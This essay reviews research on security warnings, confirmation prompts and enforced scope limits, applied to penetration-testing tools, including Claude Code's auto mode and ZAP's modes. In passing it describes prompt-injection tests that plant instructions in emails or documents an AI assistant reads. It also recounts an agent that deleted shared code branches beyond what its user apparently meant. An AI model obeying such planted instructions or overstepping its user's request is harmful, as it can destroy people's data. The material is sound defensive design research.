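The best available guide to how much to show in each place is what programmers want. *Listen to Developers!*, by Gorski, Acar and colleagues, reports on four focus groups about warnings of insecure cryptography, held in 2019 with 25 professional developers from the Cologne area, all men. The developers wanted brief messages in a console, the text window where programmers type commands and read the results. They also wanted brief log files, with more detail on request. One had a project that raised a couple of thousand warnings and did not want a page of text for each. They accepted long explanations in a code editor, which can fold them away, and in reports from automated builds. They expected the fullest account in the documentation. These opinions concern a related kind of tool, but they fit the table reasonably well.

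### Passive and interruptive warnings

A passive warning appears without stopping the task, while an interruptive one, such as a confirmation prompt, stops it until the user responds. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) compared the two in a laboratory study of phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal personal information.

The 60 participants thought they were in a study of online shopping. They bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email, where they found messages that imitated the two shops. The links led to fake login pages, which the researchers had arranged for the newer browsers to flag as phishing.

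| Warning | Participants | Entered personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive, Firefox 2 | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| Interruptive, Internet Explorer 7 | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Passive, Internet Explorer 7 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| None | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The passive warning did no better than no warning, but it was particularly badly designed. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the participant was already typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once for this reason, and two never saw it. The study is strong evidence against that design but weaker evidence against passive warnings in general.

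Half of the people shown Internet Explorer's interruptive warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those shown Firefox's. Many had probably seen a different warning, because Internet Explorer used a similar page for minor problems with a site's certificate. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it fully and more likely to ignore it. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those". A testing tool that prints the same yellow line for a slow scan and a possible server crash can lead users to ignore the crash warning for the same reason.

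Egelman and colleagues also recommend that warnings should "fail safely", so that someone who dismisses one without reading it does not reach the dangerous page. Two people in the Internet Explorer group closed the window and clicked the link again four or five times, then decided that the site was broken, and so avoided the fraud without understanding it. The advice is sensible, but it does not explain Firefox's perfect score, because closing the Firefox warning with the red X led straight to the fake site.

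Participants were grouped by the browser they already used, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and two of them had only ten people. An experimenter also sat behind each participant. The laboratory setting itself can distort behaviour. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, some because they felt safe there and others because they wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own login details did.

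Egelman's participants used their own accounts and money, which reduces this problem. Even so, the ranking of the designs is more reliable than the exact percentages. The bias may also matter less here, because an authorised tester, like a study participant, has a task to finish and someone else's permission to rely on.

### What people do outside the laboratory

Akhawe and Felt studied warnings outside the laboratory, using anonymised reports from people who had agreed to share data with the makers of Firefox and Chrome. They recorded 25,405,944 phishing, malware and SSL warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. An SSL warning appears when a browser cannot confirm that its connection to a site is secure. The cause can be an attack, but often the site's owner has set something up incorrectly.

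| Warning | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So most people heeded five of the six warnings, which is far better than researchers had expected from the laboratory studies. The gap between the two SSL figures arises partly because they count different sets of warnings. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people might have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

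Technically skilled people seemed to ignore several of the warnings more often, which is an awkward finding for testing software. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. People who ran Chrome's nightly test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the ordinary version.

The evidence for this is indirect. The browsers did not report users' skill, so the researchers inferred it from the operating system and the use of early test versions, without checking the inference. The pattern also has exceptions. Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users (13.9% against 23.5%), and Firefox users clicked through its malware warning at the same rate whether or not they used the nightly version.

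Still, there are good reasons to expect something similar among testers. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may trust their own computer's defences, feel curious about a blocked site or find warnings patronising. Testers have a further reason to proceed past a warning, since their job often involves provoking dangerous behaviour. Akhawe and Felt removed a few unusually active Chrome installations from their data because they seemed to belong to automated programs or malware researchers. Malware researchers would be typical users of a security scanner. A warning for them has to contain something they do not already know, so "this is an attack" is not enough.

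The data also show that a fact meant to affect the user's decision has to be in the warning message itself. Chrome stated the type of SSL error in the main text of its warning, and the click-through rate varied from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an untrusted issuer. Firefox put the error type in a second window, which people saw only after they had started to make an exception, and there the type of error made little difference. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's technical details.

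Extra clicks did not seem to help much either. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. The study did not vary the number of clicks on otherwise identical warnings, so this evidence is only suggestive. People may decide once and then click as often as necessary.

### Obedience without understanding

Two years later, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's SSL warning for *Improving SSL Warnings*. They followed an earlier experiment, *Experimenting at scale with google chrome's SSL warning* (2014), which tested six versions on 130,754 occasions and in which design accounted for a third to a half of the gap between Chrome and Firefox. The team wrote a shorter text without technical terms and adopted what they call opinionated design, which uses visual cues to promote one choice. They made the safe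 option a bright blue button and the option to continue a grey link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced".

They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people turned back. An adherence rate of 30% means a click-through rate of 70%.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

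The new text alone added 1.2 percentage points, and the grey design added another 26.2. The experiment did not test the old text in the new design, so it does not show whether the new wording mattered in that design. When Chrome adopted the grey version, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so the improvement was not just a reaction to something new.

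Comprehension hardly improved. In a separate survey with 7,537 responses, the team showed people the text of a warning and asked what might happen if they ignored it while checking email. Of the two possible answers, the correct one was that a hacker might read the email. With the new text, 49.2% chose it, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text, but guessing would give 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on a bank's website. With either text, only 18% chose bank statements, and most people chose "All of the above".

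Felt and colleagues consider comprehension more important than adherence and say they failed to achieve it. For a browser, obedience is a tolerable substitute because someone who turns back usually loses little. It is a much worse substitute in testing software, where a tester who obeys a warning without understanding it may skip a test the client is paying for, and one who ignores it without understanding it may crash the client's server. Developers should aim for testers to make the correct choice for the specific target, which higher adherence doesn't prove.

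Visual emphasis can still be useful, provided it promotes a safer option that does the same job. It may even work on experts, since the controlled experiment ran on early test versions of Chrome, whose users Akhawe and Felt assume to be more skilled.

### Warnings for programmers

A console has no blue buttons, and its users expect technical language. The closest evidence for such tools is an experiment by Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*. They modified PyCrypto, a library of encryption functions for the Python programming language, so that it printed a warning when a programmer used an insecure function. The warning had seven parts:

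1. a warning sign and the word "WARNING" in red
2. a brief statement of the cause, such as the use of a weak encryption method
3. the file and line number, with the code responsible
4. the possible consequences
5. a secure alternative, with code to copy
6. instructions for turning the warning off
7. links to further information

The analysis covers 53 Python developers with an average of almost 16 years' programming experience. Each had two tasks, in random order: creating and storing an encryption key, and encrypting some text. They worked in an online notebook, some with the modified library and the others with the original.

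The warning appeared in 11 cases, and in 8 of them (73%) the developer replaced the insecure code with a secure version. With the original library, there were 22 cases in which the warning would have appeared, and the developer fixed the code in only one. The odds of a fix were 8 to 3 with the warning and 1 to 21 without it, an odds ratio of (8 ÷ 3) ÷ (1 ÷ 21) = 56. A single case can change this ratio substantially. If one more developer had fixed the code without a warning, it would have been about 27, which is still a large effect. The 73% figure describes the 11 cases in which the warning appeared, not all 53 people.

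The researchers found no measurable effect on how usable the developers thought the library was. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that warnings drive users away. But only one of the ten usability questions was about error messages, and few developers saw a warning, so the study could easily have missed some irritation.

This success may not carry over fully to testing software. The PyCrypto warning was always correct because the code did use a weak method, whereas a technique that may crash a server usually doesn't crash it. The warning also appeared after the code had run, which did no harm because the developer could edit the code and run it again. The same warning would come too late after a denial-of-service test. Testing software should copy the contents of the PyCrypto warning but print them before the run.

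The later focus groups discussed this same warning, and many participants found it far too long. One joked that he had wondered about printing it as a PDF. When Gorski and colleagues asked the groups to draw their own versions, five elements were common:

- a title that states the problem
- colour
- the location in the code
- a link to details
- a word such as "WARNING" that classifies the message

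All 23 people who made a drawing included a title, but only six included a safer alternative. Several doubted that a library could know enough about their project to suggest one. They also wanted the instructions for turning off the warning to be in the documentation, because people would copy them carelessly if they were in the warning itself. They objected to red, which they associated with an error that stops the program.

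The experiment partly supports their doubts about alternatives. In three of the eight successful cases the developer used the suggested code, and in the other five the developer chose a different secure setting. At least two of those five developers seem to have had trouble fitting the suggestion into their own code. All eight still produced secure code, so an imperfect suggestion may help developers find a secure solution. The experiment did not include a shorter warning, so it does not settle the dispute about length. A sensible compromise is to keep the facts that affect the decision and move everything else to the help text.

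### Recent studies with technical users

In *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (2025), nine people with experience in C programming adapted code for CHERI, a processor design that guards against memory errors. All nine fixed the problem behind the first warning they met, and six fixed the second. The study had no comparison group, so it shows only that experienced programmers can act on one warning and get stuck on the next.

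In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study with 303 people, 39% of them in IT or technical jobs. Participants worked with AI agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or checking code. The researchers secretly arranged for the agents to mislead participants, for example through instructions hidden in a document. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed that something might be wrong. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious.

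This agrees with Egelman's result, but it does not isolate the effect of interruption, because the alert also appeared at the right moment. The paper's group sizes are also inconsistent, with three groups of about 100 people in the method section but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in the results. The ranking is plausible, but the precise differences deserve little weight.

IT professionals did slightly worse than other participants under every kind of warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. The paper reports no significance test for these gaps, but they are in the same direction as the browser data. Li and colleagues think experts judged the quality of the agent's work and trusted the process behind it without checking.

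The alert worked best where people could check the problem easily. For a web search, the share of people who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. For a travel booking, which took more effort to check, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. A warning in testing software should therefore include the evidence an operator needs to check it, such as the target's name and the line of the settings file that selected that target.

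### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose a tester is about to run the hidden-instructions test from the earlier example and has selected the company's live assistant by mistake. A poor tool prints "This technique may be dangerous". The tester knows that already, and the message gives no reason to stop. A better version might look like this, with invented names and commands:

```
WARNING: this test can send or delete real email

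Cause:    hidden-instructions puts commands in an email for the
          assistant to read. Your target is assistant-live
          (settings.yaml, line 12).
Risk:     assistant-live can use 240 staff mailboxes. If the test
          works, it may delete messages or send them to customers.
Safer:    Run the same test on the copy with invented mailboxes:
          redtest run hidden-instructions --target assistant-copy
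Proceed:  Nothing has run yet. To test assistant-live this once,
          add --allow-live-mail to your command.
More:     redtest help hidden-instructions
```

No study has tested this combination, but there is some evidence for each part. The title is based on the developers' drawings and states the danger for anyone who reads no further. It should be yellow or orange, as developers expect. The word "WARNING" has to signal danger when colour is missing, as it often is in a log file.

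The cause is in the main text because the type of error affected people's decisions in Chrome, where they could see it, but not in Firefox, where they had to look for it. The file and line number come from the PyCrypto warning. They also make the claim easy to check, which seems to have mattered in the 2026 study. Here, the file and line number alone would probably solve the problem, since the tester would see the wrong target at once.

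The risk line describes a consequence for this target. Of the 31 people who heeded a warning in the phishing study, 23 said it had made them think about the risks, while nearly all who ignored one said they did not trust it. A specific and accurate statement is easier to trust than a general one. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), summarising earlier research, recommends warnings that are concise, accurate and tied to their trigger. In Chrome's survey, though, specific examples of stolen data did not teach people what was at risk.

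The software can print this line only if someone has recorded what assistant-live is connected to. If nobody has, it should print a label such as "Unknown: this target may have access to real email" instead of omitting the line.

The safer alternative has the best experimental support, from the eight developers who fixed their code, though the experiment did not isolate its effect from those of the other six parts. It appears before the option to proceed, which is about as much opinionated design as a console allows. It also has to test the same weakness as the original test, because suggesting a milder, unrelated one would confirm the developers' suspicion that the software does not understand their work.

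The last choice shows the tester how to proceed, because people in the phishing study who read the passive warning did not know what they were supposed to do. Offering a way to proceed can also make the danger seem less serious. One participant reasoned that a warning that let him continue "couldn't be that bad". The option therefore names the danger again (`--allow-live-mail`, not `--force`) and applies to only one run. Instructions for turning the warning off permanently belong in the documentation, as the developers asked.

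Most techniques need far less text than this. For a low-hazard scan, the short ratings in the technique list are enough, and a full warning would make the serious ones stand out less. In a log file or notebook, the software can shorten even a serious warning to its title, the target and the help command, as long as the operator saw the full version before the run.

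## When to ask for confirmation

A confirmation prompt interrupts the work every time it appears, but it prevents harm only when the operator reads it and refuses. Each prompt also makes the operator a little less likely to read the next one. Adding a prompt to every risky technique may therefore protect the target less than adding only a few.

### How habituation develops

The usual explanation of habituation is that the brain forms a model of what a person sees and compares later sights with it, and attention falls when they match. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, describe this as an automatic biological response, not wilful carelessness. If they are right, telling testers to concentrate will not help much.

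Researchers can observe habituation with a brain scanner, because a familiar image produces less activity than a new one. They can also track people's eyes, which rest on fewer parts of a familiar image. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

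In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied the effect over five consecutive days. They scanned the brains of 15 people while tracking their eyes. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. On average, their eyes rested on 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth.

Within a day, each repetition reduced the number of fixations (points where the eyes rest) by about 0.25, so three repetitions reduced it by about 0.76. After a night's rest, people had regained an average of 0.37, or roughly half the loss. The brain scans also showed recovery, but it was no longer statistically significant by the fifth day.

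People rarely see 160 warnings in 15 minutes, so the team also ran a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. The app store they used, which the researchers secretly controlled, listed each app's permissions before the download. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on those four.

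Participants saw an average of only 4.74 permission warnings a day, but when the warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. In the study's statistical model, each further warning cut the odds of a rejection by about 2.7%. Over 71 warnings, about three weeks' worth, that reduces the odds from 8 to 1 to little better than even.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a second group had the same experience while seeing warnings that kept changing in appearance, and its rejection rate fell only from 87% to 76%. Changing the appearance slowed habituation but did not improve overnight recovery. The designs drew on 16 variations, half of them animated. A developer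 could copy these variations in a browser but would struggle to do so in a console.

Developers of console tools can make serious prompts look different from routine ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a notice reported the person's score and required a click on "continue". At some point a security warning appeared in place of the notice. When the warning was a location request that looked much like the score notice, about 25% of people accepted it if it appeared before any score notices, and about 46% did if it appeared after 14 of them. Habituation to the notices had carried over to a warning that people had not seen before in the experiment.

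The team found no such increase for two warnings that looked quite different, but few people accepted those warnings in either position, so a similar proportional rise would have been hard to detect. The practical advice is still easy to follow. Many console programs ask routine questions that the operator answers with "y" or the Enter key. A prompt about a live target should require a different answer, and pressing Enter should never approve it.

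### Prompts that force attention

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to make people read a prompt they had learned to ignore. In one experiment, 872 people answered the same pop-up as many times as they could. In most groups, only the "Yes" button worked for the first two and a half minutes. Then a line of text in the pop-up changed, telling them to press "No" to finish early.

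With an ordinary pop-up, 14% of people noticed the change the first time. Yellow text on a black background made almost no difference, at 15%. Other versions disabled the "Yes" button until a delay had passed or the person had done something with the text. With these, between 44% and 74% noticed the change, and making people retype the text worked best. People saw the slower versions fewer times, but this does not explain the gap, since an ordinary pop-up did no better after only 22 repetitions.

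In a more realistic experiment, people trying out online games saw what looked like a request to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary prompt, 53 of 87 installed it (61%). When they had to type the publisher's name, 31 of 96 did (32%). Typing barely changed the installation rate when the publisher was the real Microsoft (63% to 60%). But 23 of the 31 people who typed the suspicious name and still installed the software could identify the name afterwards, so they had read it and were not worried.

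Retyping seems to resist habituation. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, found that repetition cut the share of people who noticed a change in an ordinary pop-up to about a third. It found no decline for the two designs that made people interact with the changed text.

Retyping was the slowest method the team tested, and unlike swiping the mouse across the text, it did not get faster with practice. It can also discourage harmless actions. When a game requested a harmless permission, 57% of people granted it with the ordinary prompt but only 23% did when they had to type, although the typing group had only 30 people.

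### The Claude Code study

The largest test of approval prompts in technical work concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, which writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode an AI classifier does most of the checking by allowing or blocking each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

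An outside research firm hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, and Anthropic checked whether the classifier would have blocked it.

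| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers. Combining the two would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

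Anthropic's usage data suggest that real customers behave similarly. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point chosen that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Yet users reject 39% of the work plans that Claude presents for approval.

The 97% click-through rate does not show how much danger people miss, since most of the commands may be harmless. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. Still, the contrast suggests that users read plans. The bypassed sessions are more troubling, because users who turn prompts off out of annoyance lose even the 13.6%.

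### Whether the result applies to security testing

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product and had good commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. Its numbers may still be right, but the choice of dangerous commands could easily favour one side, and the announcement does not list them. It also does not explain how Anthropic chose when each dangerous command would appear. If the timing was not random, the testers who saw one after 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who saw one early.

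The testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment on code that was not theirs. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this matters in an online study with 1,236 people. Participants earned a small bonus each time they answered a pop-up correctly and lost their whole accumulated bonus if they ignored an important instruction. They made fewer mistakes when money was at stake, particularly when each click was worth more, and a first loss briefly made them more careful. So 13.6% is probably too low for developers protecting their own work. A security tester's stake is somewhere in between, since the server belongs to the client but the tester's contract may depend on keeping it running.

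The difference between coding and security testing could matter more. A command to copy a password file looks alarming in a coding session, but in an authorised attack it may be the purpose of the exercise. Both human testers and the classifier would find dangerous commands harder to recognise there. The classifier's standard rules, for example, block searches through stored credentials, which a red team may have permission to run. Neither the 13.6% nor the 89% should be taken as an estimate for testing software. The decline during a session seems more likely to carry over, since it fits the other research on habituation.

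Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The data come from real work, but users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of task, and an AI model judged the harm.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts the argument about tired users. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims. He worries most about hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, such as a project whose instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program before testing. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop such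 an attack, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, although people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare and reviewers take their time, conditions the study did not test.

### Two hundred prompts or five

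Suppose an agent asks a tester for approval 200 times a day, and one of each day's requests is dangerous. If the tester catches 13.6% of the dangerous requests, then over 20 working days they refuse about three and approve about 17.

Now suppose the software asks only five times a day and lets everything else run. The number of dangerous actions that go ahead is

D × (1 − s × c)

where D is the number of dangerous actions, s is the share of them that reach the operator as prompts, and c is the share of those that the operator refuses. The total number of prompts does not appear in the formula. Cutting it helps only if it raises c, and it may lower s.

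| Case | Share shown (s) | Share refused (c) | Dangerous actions that go ahead in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, at the study's average | 100% | 13.6% | 17.3 |
| 200 prompts in one long session each day | 100% | 8% | 18.4 |
| 5 prompts, operator as alert as early in a session | 100% | 17% | 16.6 |
| 5 prompts, operator as alert as the students with apps | 100% | 71% | 5.8 |
| The same, but the software shows only half the dangers | 50% | 71% | 12.9 |

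The 8% assumes that the tester catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the other 150. The 71% is for warnings that always looked the same, and is halfway between the students' rejection rates at the start and end of the three weeks.

The answer depends mostly on c, which nobody has measured for testing software at five prompts a day. The figure of 71% is probably optimistic, because the students had memorised four forbidden permissions and more than a third of their warnings contained one. Judging an unfamiliar command is harder. The figure of 17% may be too low, because it comes from people who were answering prompts in quick succession, and someone who expects only five a day has time to study each one. Spending a minute on each of five prompts takes five minutes in total, less than the almost 17 minutes it takes to answer 200 prompts at five seconds each.

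The other important assumption is that the software picks the right five actions to show the operator. To beat the original arrangement, the share of dangerous actions it shows (s) multiplied by the share of those the operator catches (c) has to exceed 13.6%. If the operator catches 71% of the dangerous actions they see, the software needs to show them only about a fifth of the total. If they catch 17%, it has to show them at least four fifths, and showing fewer would leave the target less safe than before.

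### A rule for interrupting

A prompt is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the burden it places on the operator. The expected harm prevented is p × c × L, where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, c is again the chance that the operator will catch the mistake, and L is the loss if the mistaken action goes ahead.

If one action in 200 is a mistake that would take four hours (14,400 seconds) to repair, and the operator catches 13.6% of these mistakes when prompted, a prompt saves 14,400 × 0.005 × 0.136, or about 10 seconds on average. That just about justifies a prompt that takes five seconds. Late in a long session, when the operator catches only 5%, the same prompt saves less than four seconds and is no longer worth showing. The prompt also takes attention away from later prompts, which this calculation leaves out.

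So the software should interrupt where at least one of p, c and L is unusually high, which gives three conditions:

- **The action is irreversible.** Nobody can repair the damage afterwards, so L is large. Deleting real email meets this condition, but a crash from which the service recovers by itself usually does not.
- **The action may be outside the scope.** A mistake is then much more likely. If the software knows that a target is forbidden, it should simply block it. A prompt suits doubtful cases, such as an approved web address that redirects to a server nobody has listed.
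- **The action is new to this operator.** The operator has not yet become habituated to the prompt, so c is at its highest, and unfamiliar settings are more likely to be wrong.

The software should run anything else without asking and log it. A routine scan of servers approved yesterday would start immediately. The software would ask for confirmation before the first use of sqlmap's risk level 3 and before every run of the hidden-instructions test against an assistant that can delete real messages.

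A test must count as new whenever its combination of technique, target and important settings is new. Otherwise, a tester who has approved the hidden-instructions test on a copy of the assistant would not see the prompt for new tests when running it on the live one. An irreversible action should require confirmation even when it is familiar. Approving out of habit will do the most harm in these cases, so a stronger form of approval is worth the extra effort.

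### Stronger forms of approval

The costs below are judgements, except where the studies above measured them.

| Form of approval | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a whole plan | Several minutes of reading before the work starts, and again if the plan changes | The start of a job, or a long run by an AI agent |
| Typing the target's name | Several seconds each time, with little improvement from practice | Irreversible actions on one named target |
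| A second person's approval | Two people's time, and a wait that may last hours | Rare actions that could harm the client's customers or other outsiders |
| Automated review | Computing costs, setting up the rules, and some blocked legitimate work | Every action in a long or unattended run |

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take seriously. For a security test, the plan should name the techniques, targets and settings, and the software should ask again only when the work departs from it. This also works on the first day, when every action is new. A vague plan is of little use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning versions of a project's code. The agent matched the names of branches on the shared server and began deleting them, although the user may have meant only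 the local copies. A user would probably have approved a plan that said "delete old branches" too, unless it also listed the branches and their locations.

Typed confirmation works best when the tester has to type the detail they are most likely to have got wrong. A tester who selected the live assistant by mistake may notice when typing `assistant-live`, but typing "yes" or "I understand" would not help them notice. Bravo-Lillo's team disabled pasting, but a console program cannot reliably do that. A script can also supply the name without anyone reading it.

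There is little direct evidence on requiring a second person's approval. The closest evidence is a laboratory experiment, summarised by Busse and colleagues, in which people learned that others could read their answers to security prompts. This auditing, combined with customised warnings, resisted habituation, but Busse and colleagues consider the extra work unrealistic in many settings. Knowing that someone may check an answer also differs from having to wait for their approval.

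Adding a second tired reviewer would probably not help much. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. About 15 of the 20 dangerous actions in the earlier example would still go ahead. In practice each may rely on the other, and they would then catch even fewer. The second person should therefore see few requests and know something that the tester does not. An engineer at the client who knows which servers handle payments would be a better choice than another tester on the same team.

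Automated review avoids fatigue, but developers have to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Claude Code's classifier uses a quick filter to flag anything doubtful, then a slower stage to reason about the flagged actions. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
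|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At 200 actions a day, the quick filter alone would raise about 17 false alarms, and both stages together would raise fewer than one. For a tool that can damage a client's systems, a developer might reasonably accept more false alarms than Anthropic did. Even at the 89% detection rate in the later study, the chance of catching all of 20 dangerous actions is only about 10%, assuming the misses are independent.

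In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A precise, approved plan could reduce these errors, because the classifier could compare each action with a list of agreed targets and techniques instead of inferring what a casual request covered. The classifier should not read the agent's own justifications, which Anthropic removes so that they cannot bias it towards approval.

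The software also needs a rule for when nobody is there to answer. Claude Code normally lets the agent look for a safer route after a block, but asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user interface, it ends the process instead. An overnight security test should never treat silence as approval. It should likewise end the process, and save the refused request and its reason so that someone can review them in the morning.

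## Limits the software enforces

An enforced limit applies in the same way to every request, even when the software runs unattended. An operator can dismiss a warning out of habit and continue, whereas an enforced limit stops the scan from starting.

A scope limit blocks authorized work when the scope in the software is out of date. If a client adds a server to a test by phone, the tester has permission to scan it, but the software will block the scan until someone updates the scope. Nearly all of these delays affect legitimate testers, because an outsider with a local copy can delete the limit. Testers will switch off a limit if that is faster than correcting it.

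### ZAP's four modes

The web scanner ZAP has a setting, described in ZAP's *Modes*, that controls where a tester may use its more dangerous features.

| Mode | Dangerous operations on addresses in scope | Dangerous operations elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Blocked | Blocked |
| Protected | Allowed | Blocked |
| Standard | Allowed | Allowed |
| ATTACK | Allowed, and ZAP scans each new page as soon as it discovers it | No restriction listed |

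The blocked operations include:

- spidering, which follows a site's links to map it
- active scanning, which sends known attacks
- fuzzing, which sends many unusual inputs
- forced browsing, which guesses the addresses of unlinked pages
- breaking, which holds a message so that the tester can change it
- resending an earlier request

Safe mode prevents most accidents by blocking most of the testing. It leaves the tester with passive scanning, in which ZAP only examines the traffic between the tester's browser and the site. In their answers to common questions, ZAP's developers describe passive scanning as completely safe and spidering as "a bit more dangerous", and warn that active scanning may create, change or delete data.

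Protected mode is the better compromise, but the tester has to define the scope. In ZAP, a tester does this by creating a context, a group of web addresses that make up one application. According to ZAP's *Scope*, nothing is in scope by default. Simon Bennetts, the project's leader, told sugaobilboa (2023) in *ZAP modes* that once a context exists, ZAP treats it as in scope unless the tester specifies otherwise. Starting with an empty scope is sensible because a tester who forgets to define it gets a blocked scan rather than an accidental attack.

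That protection applies only in Protected mode, and new users start in Standard. ZAP's page on modes recommends Protected without naming the starting mode, but the official beginner's guide makes it fairly clear that it is Standard. The guide tells worried users to switch to Safe mode, and its first exercise is to type a web address and click "Attack" without defining a scope (ZAP), a scan that Protected mode would block. In 2017, a newcomer who had just installed ZAP also described changing the mode from Standard.

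The developers describe Standard mode as working "as in previous releases", so they probably kept it as the default to avoid changing anything for existing users. Protected mode with an empty scope would also make a beginner's first scan fail. But a beginner who types an address and clicks "Attack" has already named a target, so ZAP could start in Protected mode and treat that address as the scope for that scan. This would not catch a mistyped address, but it would stop later actions from reaching other sites, with almost no inconvenience to the tester.

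Employers can select Protected mode for automated ZAP runs without waiting for a new default. Joshi (2021) found, in *How to set Protected mode in ZAP docker?*, that adding `-config view.mode=protect` to the start command does this.

### A newcomer's active scan

In *Regarding actual damage that can be done on Attack mode*, the newcomer Iono (2017) cited ZAP's warning that a scan can do "actual damage" and asked the user group what kind, including whether it could corrupt the database or overwrite files. One member advised assuming "total destruction" and testing only on a separate, backed-up copy. Bennetts was more reassuring, writing that ZAP tries to find flaws without deliberately causing damage. But he added that damage is always possible and did not recommend ATTACK mode on a live system.

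It turned out that Iono had already run the scan. Following the tutorial, the newcomer had switched to ATTACK mode, clicked "Attack" and then started an active scan. Bennetts asked whether ZAP had been logged in to the application, because a scan can do more harm with a user's privileges. It had not. The scan found one serious flaw, in an unused file, and Iono saw nothing wrong with the application afterwards. Bennetts advised removing the file and keeping ZAP away from production sites in future.

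Protected mode might not have prevented this. The application was Iono's own, so adding it to the scope would have been natural, and ZAP would then have run the same attacks on the same live site. A list of permitted addresses does not show which are live systems and which are copies unless someone records it.

The names may have contributed too. The "Attack" button works in Standard mode and does not turn on ATTACK mode, but a beginner could easily think it does. Six years later, sugaobilboa asked whether clicking the button meant using Attack mode, "even against other URLs", and Bennetts said no.

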